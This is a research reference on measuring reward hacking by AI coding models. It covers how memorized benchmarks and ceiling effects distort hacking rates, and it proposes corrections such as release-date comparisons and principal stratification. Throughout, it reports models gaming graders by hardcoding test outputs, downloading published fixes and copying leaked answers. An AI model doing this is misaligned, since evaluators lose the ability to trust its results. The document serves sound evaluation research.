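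The 47 public models ranked almost the same on the original questions as on the paraphrased ones (rank correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. A second comparison, with newly written questions, confirmed an advantage in only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark. The method could detect larger effects. On the arithmetic benchmark, two of the deliberately contaminated models fell 10 and 17 places when scored on paraphrases.

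This is good evidence that memorization did not distort these rankings much. It is weaker evidence about whether memorization inflated the public models' scores, because Xiao and Cheng compared each public model with the group's median. They acknowledge that this method cannot detect contamination shared by every model, since the comparison would look the same whether all the models had memorized a benchmark equally or none had. The method can also miss models that trained on paraphrases, and none of the four benchmarks involves coding.

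### Why the reassurance does not extend to hacking rates

Leaderboard scores count passes, but if a model hacks only when stuck, its hacking rate depends on how many problems it still can't solve. The same number of extra passes can remove a small share of one model's failures and most of another's. In this invented example, memorization adds ten percentage points to both models' solve rates. When stuck, Model A hacks in 5 percent of runs and Model B in 20 percent.

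| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate without memorization | 60% | 85% |
| Hacking rate without memorization | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Solve rate with memorization | 70% | 95% |
| Hacking rate with memorization | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Model B leads the leaderboard by 25 points in both cases, but the order of the hacking rates reverses. The order would stay the same if both models instead recalled the solutions to half of the problems they would have failed, because both hacking rates would halve.

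Differences in contamination that are too small to matter on a leaderboard can also greatly change a hacking rate. Among the public models, the difference in contamination had a median of zero and a 95th percentile of 3.5 points. An extra 3.5 points would raise a solve rate from 95 percent to 98.5 percent, removing 70 percent of the failures. Xiao and Cheng did not study hacking, so their finding about rankings does not show that comparisons of hacking rates near the ceiling are reliable.

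### Memorized repository tasks

There is now strong evidence that models have memorized SWE-bench tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal the description of each SWE-bench Verified task piece by piece to a model that had no access to the code. For more than 65 percent of tasks, each model supplied relevant details that were not in the prompt. A model that knows the project could guess some of these details, such as the name of the affected file. But for more than 18 percent of tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests, which would be much harder to guess.

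The researchers then tested whether familiarity affects performance. They disguised each repository by renaming its files, classes and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting code near the bug, without changing how the software behaved. They also reworded the task description. The last column below shows the share of failures on the disguised version that disappear when the model works on the original.

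| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Failures removed by familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 18% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 most exposed tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 13% |

If these models hacked only when stuck, and were equally likely to hack each time they got stuck, familiarity would lower their hacking rates by 13 to 25 percent, far less than the tenfold drop in the earlier example. The true effect could be larger, because a model may still remember the logic of a fix after the names have changed.

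It could also be smaller. Renaming caused most of the drop, and the new names may simply be less helpful. In one example, QuerySet, a name that suggests a database query, became LedgerSuite. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues tried the disguise on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 17.27 percent with or without it. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because 17.27 percent is only 19 tasks. If the disguise alone had reduced GPT-5.4-mini's passes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could hide.

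The researchers did not count hacks either. Repeating the experiment with a hack detector would be useful, but the disguise also made runs longer, which could partly explain any rise in hacking. On one bug in the web framework Django, an agent took 217 actions with the disguise and 37 without it before submitting the same fix.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because the scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a memory of roughly which Django version introduced that parameter.

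OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so its audit does not show how often memorization raised a model's score.

The 31 tasks are some of the best for seeing whether a model hacks when stuck, because a model working only from the description would normally fail them. If the model solves a task from memory, it doesn't get stuck, so evaluators can't see whether it would have hacked.

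### When memory supplies the exploit

Memorization can also raise the hacking rate. The hardcoded samples in *X-Coder* failed the hidden tests because the model had access to only the visible cases. A model that had memorized the hidden cases during training could hardcode those as well. Its program would pass the hidden tests without a general method, and an evaluator who relied on those tests would count it as legitimate.

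In the earlier formula, remembering a solution raises the honest solve rate, s, so the model gets stuck in fewer runs. Remembering the tests can raise p, the conditional hacking rate, because the model now has a hack that works. It may also raise g, the rate of unnecessary hacking, since copying a remembered output takes less effort than solving the problem. If memory raises s from 0.50 to 0.95, p would have to rise about tenfold to keep the hacking rate from falling. If the model remembers only the tests, s does not change, and any increase in p raises the hacking rate.

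It is unknown which effect is larger in practice. Chen and colleagues put recall of the fix and recall of the tests in one category, so their 18 percent figure does not show how often a model recalled only the tests. Neither they nor OpenAI reports a model hardcoding outputs that it remembered from training. The measured hacking rate could fall even if the true rate rises, because hacks built on remembered tests are harder to detect.

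### Whether recalling a fix is honest work

Gui counts recall as honest work because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. This fits awkwardly with Gui's definition of reward hacking as obtaining the answer instead of deriving it, since a model that recites a fix has not derived it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* also excludes recall from reward hacking, because a remembered fix still passes after the evaluator closes every loophole. CAISI's test is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and this could include recall, since an evaluator who wants to know if a model can repair software does not want it to recite the repair.

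The exam literature also uses "cheater" inconsistently. Severo and colleagues apply the label to any student who knows a question in advance, whether through illicit access, which they describe as academic cheating, or through overexposure. Shu classifies people by how much their scores gained, so someone who cheated without benefiting counts as a non-cheater. That is reasonable when the aim is to protect the validity of scores, but applied to language models, it would label a model a cheater because of what its developer put in the training data.

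Gui's choice not to count recall as hacking seems right for measuring propensity. Recall requires no decision to get around the grader, and the model cannot choose to forget what it learned. Counting recall would also make other kinds of hacking hard to see in the total. If models used their memory on the 18 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks where they could recall parts of the fix or tests, the hacking rate would be at least 18 percent. By comparison, CAISI's lower bounds for successful cheating on that benchmark were 0.1 and 0.2 percent.

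Counting those runs as ordinary honest passes also has a drawback, because they enlarge the denominator of the hacking rate without testing the model's honesty. If a model hacks in 10 of 1,000 runs and passes 180 others through recall, its hacking rate is 1.0 percent over all runs and 1.2 percent with the recalled passes excluded. The difference grows with the share of remembered problems. With the same 10 hacks and 800 recalled passes, the second rate would be 5 percent.

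To exclude recalled passes, an evaluator would first have to identify them, and transcripts often don't help much. GPT-5.2 happened to mention the Django version in its reasoning, but a model that writes a remembered fix without comment and then tests it looks much like one that found the bug quickly. Remembered outputs are easier to classify once found, because a program that only prints stored answers is a hack wherever the model learned them.

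## Comparing problems published before and after a model's training cutoff

Evaluators can rarely tell from a single transcript whether a model solved a problem from memory, but they can look for signs of memorization by comparing its solve rates on problems published before and after its training cutoff. The model may have seen the older problems in training, but not the newer ones. A much higher solve rate on the older problems suggests memorization, and outsiders can make this comparison without access to the training data.

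### The first comparisons

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023). They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a cutoff of September 2021, on programming problems from Codeforces and mathematical puzzles from Project Euler. Both sites had published problems steadily for more than a decade. In an earlier informal check, GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

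A drop like that could mean that the recent problems were harder, so Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem's name appeared in public code on GitHub. On 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of passing a test rose by 4.5 percent for each unit increase in the logarithm of that count, after adjusting for difficulty. On 1,378 problems from after it, the increase was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +1.4 percent. If GPT-4 were just better at the kind of problem that people like to discuss, the relationship should have appeared in both groups. The difference between the groups is therefore better evidence of memorization than the drop alone.

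On Project Euler, the same increase was 47.8 percent for puzzles published before the cutoff. Neither model solved any of the roughly 70 puzzles published after it, and this floor effect left no successes to relate to the GitHub counts.

LiveCodeBench made the comparison routine in 2024 by attaching a contest date to every problem. Jain and colleagues found that some models' scores dropped sharply on newer LeetCode problems. One DeepSeek model passed about 60 percent of those from May 2023 and almost none from September, when it was released. GPT-4o's results fell on problems published from November 2023, its stated cutoff. On AtCoder problems, however, results were fairly stable from month to month. A model that was generally worse at new problems should have dropped on both sites, so the likelier explanation is that LeetCode solutions were more common in the training data. Several other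 models, including GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models, showed no sharp drop.

Software repair benchmarks have adopted the idea too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep collecting new issues to limit contamination. Researchers have also become more skeptical of conclusions drawn from a simple before-and-after difference.

### What else changes at the cutoff

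Later contests may be harder. If LeetCode's problems became more difficult in the autumn of 2023, every model's solve rate would fall, regardless of what it had memorized. Comparing problems with the same difficulty label helps only if LeetCode assigned the labels by the same standards throughout.

A model may also know more about the period shortly before its cutoff, for legitimate reasons. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, demonstrated this with forecasting questions, such as whether a country would enter a recession by a certain date. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half. When Zhang and Stadie scored all five models over the same short period, the differences almost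 disappeared.

This problem may be worse for repairs to existing software, because libraries keep changing, and is probably milder for contest puzzles, which rely on algorithms, such as sorting, that don't go out of date in six months.

Zhang and Stadie also prove that a model's scores and the dates alone cannot establish how much memorization has raised the scores. A model could score equally well on problems from before and after the cutoff even if it had memorized some of the older ones, because those problems could be harder and memorization could make up the difference.

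The cutoff is often uncertain. Developers usually give only a month, and sometimes only a year. Researchers can disagree by more than a year. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, date the cutoff of DeepSeek-R1 to October 2023, while Zhang and Stadie include the model among those with cutoffs in 2025. A wrong date puts seen and unseen problems in the same group, which usually makes a real difference look smaller. Using the release date instead, as LiveCodeBench does when a developer publishes no cutoff, keeps seen problems out of the newer group but moves some unseen problems into the older one.

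Later stages of training can also add newer material. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Among newer Codeforces problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo still did slightly better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, and they suggest that it may have seen more of this later data. The relationship was weak (p = 0.08) and could be due to chance.

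Finally, a new problem can be a reworded version of an old one. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items that would teach a model to solve a test problem even though the wording differs. At least 76 percent of the Codeforces problems they checked had one, although they searched only 1 percent of the pretraining data, plus all the data from later stages. Standard methods for removing test problems from training data, used together, caught about 11 percent of these duplicates.

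Spiesberger and colleagues did not sort the problems by date, so the 76 percent does not show how many new problems closely match older ones. Some surely do, because contest authors reuse well-known techniques.

Training on old problems can also improve accuracy on new problems that don't duplicate them. In one experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on that half and by 9 points on the other half, so a comparison of seen and unseen problems would detect only the 8-point difference. When they trained on reworded versions instead, accuracy rose by 2 points on the seen half and 7 on the unseen half, so the comparison would have wrongly suggested that training lowered accuracy.

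### Using other models as controls

One way to account for changes in the problems is a difference-in-differences design, which compares the model with others that attempted the same problems. If the model's solve rate falls by 15 points after its cutoff and the other models' rate falls by 6 over the same dates, the extra drop is 9 points.

Zhang and Stadie applied the design to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. They compared problems from the 160 days before a model's cutoff with problems from the 160 days after it. For GPT-4o, they compared about 207 older problems with 194 newer ones. As controls, they chose models whose cutoffs they placed after the last problem. These models may well have memorized problems from the whole period, but this does not bias the comparison if it helps them equally before and after the cutoff of the model under study.

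They first analyzed published results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then ran four newer models themselves with a different set of controls:

| Model | Cutoff | Extra drop after cutoff, in points | Zhang and Stadie's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | Detection |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | Detection, but less robust |
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | No significant effect |
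| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | 5.1 | No detection claimed |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | Assumption about controls failed |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 | No significant effect |

They also repeated the calculation at placebo dates, which were not the model's cutoff, so memorization should cause no sudden change there. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had significant drops at their own cutoffs but at none of the placebo dates. Claude's estimate for December 2024 was larger, at 12.8 points, but very imprecise because the window ran past the end of the data.

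GPT-4o's result is firmer than Claude's. It stayed between 8.4 and 10.0 points when Zhang and Stadie varied the window from 100 to 300 days on each side, although it was significant only for windows of 160 days or more. It also held when they compared problems of similar difficulty. The same adjustment reduced Claude's estimate to 7.9 points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

The disagreement over DeepSeek-R1's cutoff probably made little difference to GPT-4o's estimated drop, which was 8.6 points with R1 as the only control and 9.4 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only control. It could have mattered because R1's possible cutoff of October 2023 is also GPT-4o's, and a drop in R1's results at that date would have cancelled part of GPT-4o's.

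The results for DeepSeek-V3-0324 show why placebo dates are useful. Without them, its borderline 5.1-point drop at the official cutoff (p = 0.050) could be read as weak evidence of memorization up to July 2024. The drops at two placebo dates, April and May 2024, were larger and statistically significant, at 7.9 and 10.3 points. Zhang and Stadie did not claim to have detected memorization. They suggest that the training data may have contained solutions to contests from that spring, without a sharp break at the official cutoff.

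GPT-5's negative estimate means that it did relatively better on newer problems, which memorizing older ones should not cause. Zhang and Stadie conclude that GPT-5 and the controls responded differently to the change in problems, which violates an assumption of the method. This seems to be a general risk when models have very different solve rates. When problems get harder, a model that solves nearly everything may lose 2 points while a weaker one loses 10.

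Even a clear result can't be used to correct a benchmark score, because it measures the change around the cutoff, and memorization may be stronger or weaker on much older problems. Zhang and Stadie tried to estimate the total effect for GPT-4o by comparing it with an older version of GPT-4 that predates every problem. Their estimates ranged from 14.5 to 16.8 points, but they rejected the older model as a control because its results rose and fell over time differently from GPT-4o's.

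This comparison also has a ceiling effect. A model that recalls a solution half the time and otherwise works honestly fails half as often as it would without recall. That raises a solve rate of 50 percent to 75 percent, but a solve rate of 95 percent to only 97.5 percent. The confidence interval for GPT-5-Mini allows a drop of up to 7.2 points. So even when the comparison finds no significant memorization, there could still be enough to distort a hacking rate.

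### Rewritten problems

The decline after the cutoff also depends on how the problems are worded. Zhang and colleagues took 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024 and had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite the problem statements so that the same solutions applied. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both did worse on the original versions of problems published after their cutoffs, but neither showed a clear decline on the rewritten versions.

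They found a similar pattern with questions based on scientific papers. On multi-step problems that a model had written from the papers' theorems, eight models averaged 2.2 points higher when the papers came out after the tested models' cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from abstracts, scores mostly fell after the cutoffs, usually by a few points.

The obvious explanation is that rewriting prevents the model from recognizing the problem, and an additional experiment supports this. Zhang and colleagues picked 40 papers that were definitely in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, and estimated which training documents most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5 percent of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5 percent of the rewritten ones.

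They stress that contamination can be present without a decline, since these 40 papers were contaminated by design. If an evaluator paraphrases an old benchmark and finds equal solve rates on either side of the cutoff, the paraphrasing may have removed the benefit of memorization or only made it harder to detect. To find out which, the evaluator would have to compare solve rates on the original and paraphrased versions of the same problems. If paraphrasing blocks recall, the solve rate should fall mainly on problems published before the cutoff.

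Paraphrasing old problems in a way that blocks recall would be useful for a hacking evaluation because the model would get stuck on them again. The evidence that paraphrasing blocks recall on coding problems comes from only two models, both now old.

### A release-date test for hacking rates

The same design could show whether memorization affects hacking. The following test is this reference's own proposal, not a published method. An evaluator would give a model problems published before and after its training cutoff, with the same exploit available on all of them, and count the hacks. The evaluator would also run the same problems with the exploit closed to estimate how often the model solves them honestly, counting recalled solutions as honest.

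If memorization affects hacking only by making older problems easier, then problems published after the cutoff should have a lower honest solve rate and a higher hacking rate over all runs, but the same conditional hacking rate. A change in the conditional rate would suggest another cause. For example, the model may remember the tests for older problems, which would give it a hack that doesn't work on newer ones.

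Here are invented results for 1,000 runs on each side, in a model that hacks only when it would otherwise fail:

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solve rate | 90% | 70% |
| Runs where honest work fails | 100 | 300 |
| **If memory only makes problems easier** | | |
| Hacks | 10 | 30 |
| Hacking rate over all runs | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Conditional hacking rate | 10% | 10% |
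| **If the model also remembers tests** | | |
| Hacks | 25 | 30 |
| Hacking rate over all runs | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Conditional hacking rate | 25% | 10% |

In the second case, the hacking rate over all runs barely changes because memorization has two large effects that nearly cancel out. An evaluator who looks only at that rate might conclude that memorization has no effect on hacking.

A control model with a later cutoff would help separate memorization from changes in the problems. If the control's honest solve rate falls from 80 to 75 percent, harder problems may account for 5 points of the first model's 20-point drop, leaving 15 for memorization. If the control's conditional hacking rate changes in the same way as the first model's, the change is probably due to the problems.

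The conditional rate can also change for reasons unrelated to remembered tests, such as a different mix of failures. Suppose the model fails 200 medium and 100 hard problems published after the cutoff, and hacks in 5 percent of the medium failures and 20 percent of the hard ones. That makes 30 hacks in 300 failures, or 10 percent. If memory reduces the failures on older problems to 40 medium and 60 hard ones, the conditional rate before the cutoff is 14 percent, even though the model's hacking rate at each difficulty is unchanged. The evaluator should therefore compare problems of similar difficulty, using ratings that don't depend on the model's own results.

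Unnecessary hacking causes a larger error. If the model in the first case also hacks in 2 percent of the runs it could have passed honestly, the totals rise to 28 hacks before the cutoff and 44 after it. Dividing these totals by the number of honest failures gives 28 percent and about 15 percent, which looks much like the case with remembered tests. The evaluator could correct for this by estimating the rate of unnecessary hacking from problems that the model almost always solves when the exploit is closed.

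The exploit must also be equally easy to use on problems from before and after the cutoff. If the exploit is looking up answers, older problems will usually have more solutions online. The evaluator can avoid this by planting an identical exploit in every problem.

The test needs a lot of data. With 10 hacks in 100 failures on one side and 30 in 300 on the other, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in conditional rates is about plus or minus 7 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish 25 percent from 10 percent, but not 13 percent from 10 percent. LiveCodeBench had about 200 problems on each side of GPT-4o's cutoff, so 1,000 runs per side would require five attempts at each problem, and repeated attempts provide less information than attempts at new problems.

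### Evidence from nominally new problems

In a limited search, we found no study that compares hacking rates by problem release date. EvilGenie would suit this comparison because its LiveCodeBench problems have contest dates. But Gabor and colleagues group their results by whether a problem is ambiguous, and the 4 hardcoded programs in 435 runs on the ordinary problems are too few to split by date.

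The nearest substitute is *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models on two sets of software tasks. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from public repositories, and DeepSWE, which is newer, has 113 original tasks. A panel of three language models checked every run for shortcuts, such as downloading the published fix. The solve rates below come from runs where the models had no network access and were told to work independently. The attempt rates come from runs with network access and no such instruction.

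| Model | Solve rate, SWE-bench Multilingual | Solve rate, DeepSWE | Shortcut attempts, SWE-bench Multilingual | Shortcut attempts, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.1% | 44.8% | 60.7% | 89.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 75.0% | 64.9% | 84.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 79.0% | 58.7% | 90.1% | 74.6% |

All three models solved fewer tasks on DeepSWE than on the other benchmark. If they attempted shortcuts only when stuck, and were equally likely to do so when stuck on either benchmark, all three should have attempted more shortcuts on DeepSWE, but only DeepSeek's model did.

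This does not show that memorization leaves hacking unchanged or reduces it. The two benchmarks differ in programming language, task length and probably whether a published fix exists, and the comparison is not based on the models' training cutoffs. Ludwig and colleagues also count it as a shortcut when a model reconstructs code from memory, so their rates combine recall with the behavior that a release-date test would need to measure separately.

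The figures suggest that unnecessary shortcuts can be very common. GLM-5.3-Flash attempted a shortcut in 84.7 percent of its runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, but failed only 25 percent of the time when working independently. Even if every run it would have failed included a shortcut attempt, about 60 of every 100 runs must have included an attempt on a task it could have solved. For a model like this, dividing all shortcut attempts by failures when working independently would give a conditional rate above 100 percent.

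A model may also have already seen a problem that is new to a benchmark. The repair tasks in *Coding or Cheating?* come from repositories that have long been public, although Gui describes the tasks as unseen. *Coding or Cheating?* also counts recall as honest work and does not split its results by date.

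## Statistical corrections for ceiling effects

An evaluator who measured hacking rates on a benchmark that was too easy may not have the budget to run another. Psychologists and economists have developed corrections for the same problem in test scores and survey answers. The best-known correction works well on scores but does not suit hacking rates. Other methods fit better, though each depends on assumptions that may be false.

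### Corrections for test scores

The economist James Tobin proposed the standard correction in 1958, now known as the Tobit model. As Amemiya explains in *Tobit Models*, Tobin was studying household spending on durable goods, which cannot be negative. The model assumes that each case has an underlying value, y\*, which the data show only up to a limit. On a test with a maximum score of c, the recorded score y is

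y = y\* if y\* is below c

y = c if y\* is c or higher

A score at the limit c is censored, meaning the underlying value is known only to be at least c. Someone who remembers every word on a 12-word list might have remembered 15 from a longer one. The Tobit model treats that person's score as "12 or more" instead of exactly 12. To do this, it assumes that the underlying values follow a particular distribution, usually the normal one. A score below the limit enters the calculation as the probability density at that score, and a score at the limit enters as the probability that the underlying value is c or more.

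Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, tested the correction on simulated data. They generated scores for 200 people on five occasions, with a true average improvement of 5.00 points, and cut the scores off at a maximum that 43 percent of people reached by the last occasion. An ordinary growth model estimated the improvement at 4.16 points, and the Tobit version at 5.00. The ceiling also made steady improvement appear to slow down. A standard test correctly selected a straight line over a curve in 95.4 percent of the simulations without a ceiling, but in none of those with the lowest ceiling.

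In real data, the correction changed how age groups ranked by improvement. Adults of different ages tried four times to recall a list of 12 words, and by the fourth attempt 44 percent of those under 40 had full marks, compared with 16 percent of those aged 60 or over. The youngest group's estimated improvement was the smallest in the ordinary model (3.57 words, against 3.81 for the oldest) but the largest in the Tobit model (4.30 words, against 3.96). These differences are small compared with their margins of error, but they show how a ceiling can make the highest-scoring group appear to improve least.

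Ignoring a ceiling can cause more false findings as the sample grows. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated people who took a test twice with no true change in the average, but with more widely spread scores the second time. When 30 percent of people had full marks on the first test, an analysis that ignored the ceiling wrongly found a change in 23 percent of simulations with 50 people and in 99 percent of those with 500. The ceiling lowers the average more when scores are more spread out, and this false difference is easier to detect in a larger sample. The Tobit model kept the rate of false findings near the intended 5 percent.

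The Tobit model does well in these simulations partly because the underlying scores were normal. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, simulated several other ways a ceiling or floor can arise. Transforming the data helped when the transformation matched how the limit arose, but could otherwise be ineffective. In some cases, the estimate became more biased and more certain as the ceiling effect grew.

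### Why a run without a hack is not a censored score

A full mark on a memory test may hide a higher true score. A run without a hack doesn't hide a true value, because the model really did not hack. But if the model solved the problem honestly, the run reveals little about what it would have done if stuck.

Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish a true zero, such as the alcohol use of someone who drank nothing, from a ceiling score, which stands in for some larger value. Wang and Li add that the two kinds of data need different methods.

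A Tobit model would move the estimate in the wrong direction. With zero as the limit, it would treat hacking rates of zero as hidden values below zero and estimate an average lower than the observed one. But if coding models hack only when stuck, their hacking rate when stuck is at least as high as the observed rate, and much higher near the ceiling.

Cragg (1971), in *Some Statistical Models for Limited Dependent Variables*, examined several other models for variables that have a real chance of being exactly zero, again with durable goods as the application. A two-part model of this type separates the decision to buy from the amount spent, but it doesn't distinguish a household that spends nothing because its refrigerator works from one that has decided to live with a broken refrigerator. The equivalent distinction is essential for reward hacking, where an AI model may not hack because it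 can solve the task, or may not hack even though it can't.

### Hacks per honest failure

The simplest correction that suits hacking is to divide the number of hacks by the number of runs in which honest work would have failed. Suppose a model hacks in 5 of 1,000 runs. The evaluator closes the exploit, runs the model another 500 times on the same problems, and sees 25 failures. Honest work therefore fails about 5 percent of the time, so it would have failed in about 50 of the first 1,000 runs. The estimated conditional hacking rate is 5 in 50, or 10 percent.

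Near the ceiling, small errors in the solve rate cause large errors in the conditional rate. With 25 failures in 500 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3.3 to 7.3 percent, which alone allows a conditional rate from 7 to 15 percent. The small number of hacks adds even more uncertainty, and by itself allows a range of about 3 to 23 percent.

This correction also assumes that the model never hacks when it could have passed honestly, which was clearly false for Claude Opus 4.8 on the Cybench puzzles.

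### Re-weighting to a stated mix of difficulties

An evaluator can instead calculate the overall hacking rate for a stated mix of problems by measuring the rate at each difficulty level, multiplying each rate by that level's share of the mix, and adding the results.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports the rates needed for re-weighting across its standard and hard variants. Gemini 2.5 Pro hacked in 4.6 percent of runs on the standard variants and 9.7 percent on the hard ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked in 3.9 and 8.2 percent. If one evaluator tested Gemini on a set with 90 percent standard tasks and another tested Claude on an even split, Gemini would appear to hack less, at 5.1 percent against 6.1. Re-weighting Gemini's results to an even split raises its rate to 7.2 percent, so Claude has the lower rate, as it does on both the standard and hard variants.

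The same mix of tasks can still be harder for one model than for another. If one model fails 10 percent of the hard tasks and another fails 40 percent, the second has four times as many opportunities to hack. The evaluator could instead group problems by each model's own solve rate, so that the models get stuck equally often, but on different problems. Using the same mix of tasks is more useful to a company choosing a model for a known workload, while matching on solve rate is better for comparing models' propensity to hack.

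Re-weighting can also make an estimate depend on very few runs. If 990 easy runs contain no hacks and 10 hard runs contain one, the raw rate is 0.1 percent. Giving the easy and hard groups equal weight raises the estimate to 5 percent, but it would have been zero without that one hack and 10 percent with one more.

### Mixture models

A mixture model treats the runs without hacks as a mix of runs in which the evaluated model had no opportunity to hack and runs in which it had an opportunity but did not take it. The total number of hacks is not enough to distinguish these two groups.

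Repeated runs can help if some problems always offer an occasion to hack and others never do. The table shows the expected results for 100 problems with five runs each, with a hacking rate of 10 percent in both columns.

| Hacks in five runs | All 100 problems offer an occasion, model takes 10% | 20 problems offer an occasion, model takes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 problems | 81 problems |
| One | 33 problems | 3 problems |
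| Two or more | 8 problems | 16 problems |

Clustering of hacks on a few problems doesn't show whether the model had no occasion to hack on the others or was unable or unwilling to. In a set of 100 problems, hacks could cluster on 20 because the model got stuck only on those, because the exploit was easy to find only on those, or because the model got stuck on all 100 but was willing to hack on only some kinds of problem.

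It also disappears at low hacking rates. If the model hacked on 1 percent of the occasions in the first column and 5 percent in the second, the evaluator would expect five hacks in 500 runs either way. In most evaluations, no problem would then have more than one hack, and the two explanations would look the same.

Evidence from inside the run is more useful. For example, repeated failures on the visible tests are a sign that the model was stuck, whether or not it went on to hack. The internal measure of task badness in *Breaking Bad* is another possible sign.

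### Extending a fitted curve

If hacking rises with difficulty, an evaluator might fit a curve to the easier problems and extend it to harder ones, but the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose a model's conditional hacking rate is 5 percent on problems it solves 95 percent of the time and 10 percent on problems it solves 80 percent of the time. Three curves that fit both points exactly give different predictions for problems it solves only 5 percent of the time. A straight line predicts 35 percent, a logistic curve fitted to difficulty on the scale of item response theory predicts 47 percent, and a curve that levels off after the second point predicts 10 percent.

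In the chained tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hacking jumped at the fifth step and then leveled off. A smooth curve fitted to the first four chain lengths would have missed the jump, and one that followed the jump would have predicted too much hacking at six and seven steps. The hacking rate also varies with the tasks. At five steps it averaged 8.1 percent on the main tasks, but only 2.3 percent on a companion set of smaller ones.

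Šimkovic and Träuble recommend that researchers at least find the range in which their measure responds evenly and limit their conclusions to that range. For a hacking evaluation, this means not making claims about problems much harder than those the model attempted.

### The missing honest result

When a model hacks, evaluators cannot observe whether it would have solved the problem honestly. Similarly, medical researchers cannot measure outcomes in patients who die before the end of a trial. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry*, a study of feeding tubes, therefore defines the tube's effect for patients who would have been alive at the time of measurement with or without it.

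This approach is called principal stratification, which *Informed decision‐making* credits to Frangakis and Rubin. Each participant has two potential outcomes, one under each treatment, but researchers observe only one. They group participants into strata by what would have happened under both treatments.

For reward hacking, the two conditions are an available exploit and a removed one:

| | Hacks if the exploit is available | Does not hack if the exploit is available |
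|---|---|---|
| **Would pass with the exploit removed** | Unnecessary hack | No need to hack |
| **Would fail with the exploit removed** | Last-resort hack | Occasion declined |

The conditional hacking rate is the share of the bottom row that hacks. An evaluator can estimate it by running the same model on the same problems with and without the exploit. Here are invented results for 1,000 runs in each condition:

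| | Exploit removed | Exploit available |
|---|---|---|
| Honest passes | 900 | 890 |
| Honest failures | 100 | 70 |
| Hacks | 0 | 40 |

Without the exploit, 100 runs fail. With it, only 70 runs fail honestly, so the other 30 expected failures must be among the 40 hacks. The conditional hacking rate is therefore 30 percent, and the remaining 10 hacks were unnecessary. In general, if f is the failure rate with the exploit removed and b is the share of runs that fail without a hack when it is available,

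conditional hacking rate = (f − b)/f

This formula accounts for unnecessary hacks, unlike the simple ratio of hacks to honest failures, which would give 40 percent here. But it subtracts one uncertain number from another. If the runs are independent, the difference of 30 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 24.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* doesn't quite show whether models needed hacks to succeed. Its hardened environment, which closed many of the exploits, reduced the average hacking rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The benchmark checks answers separately from how the model got them, so a hack can fail. The success rate may have held steady because the models could solve the tasks without hacking, or because they hacked on tasks they would have failed anyway and the hacks failed too.

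The paper reports success and hacking separately, but not the share of hacked runs that were correct. If we ignore the few hacks left in the hardened environment, the averages are consistent with any conditional hacking rate from about 2 to 38 percent. A count of the failed runs without a hack would reduce this range to a single estimate. The paper also describes an o3 run that copied a leaked answer. The same agent solved the task honestly after the leak was removed, so the hack may have been unnecessary. However, the later success does not prove that the original run would have passed without it.

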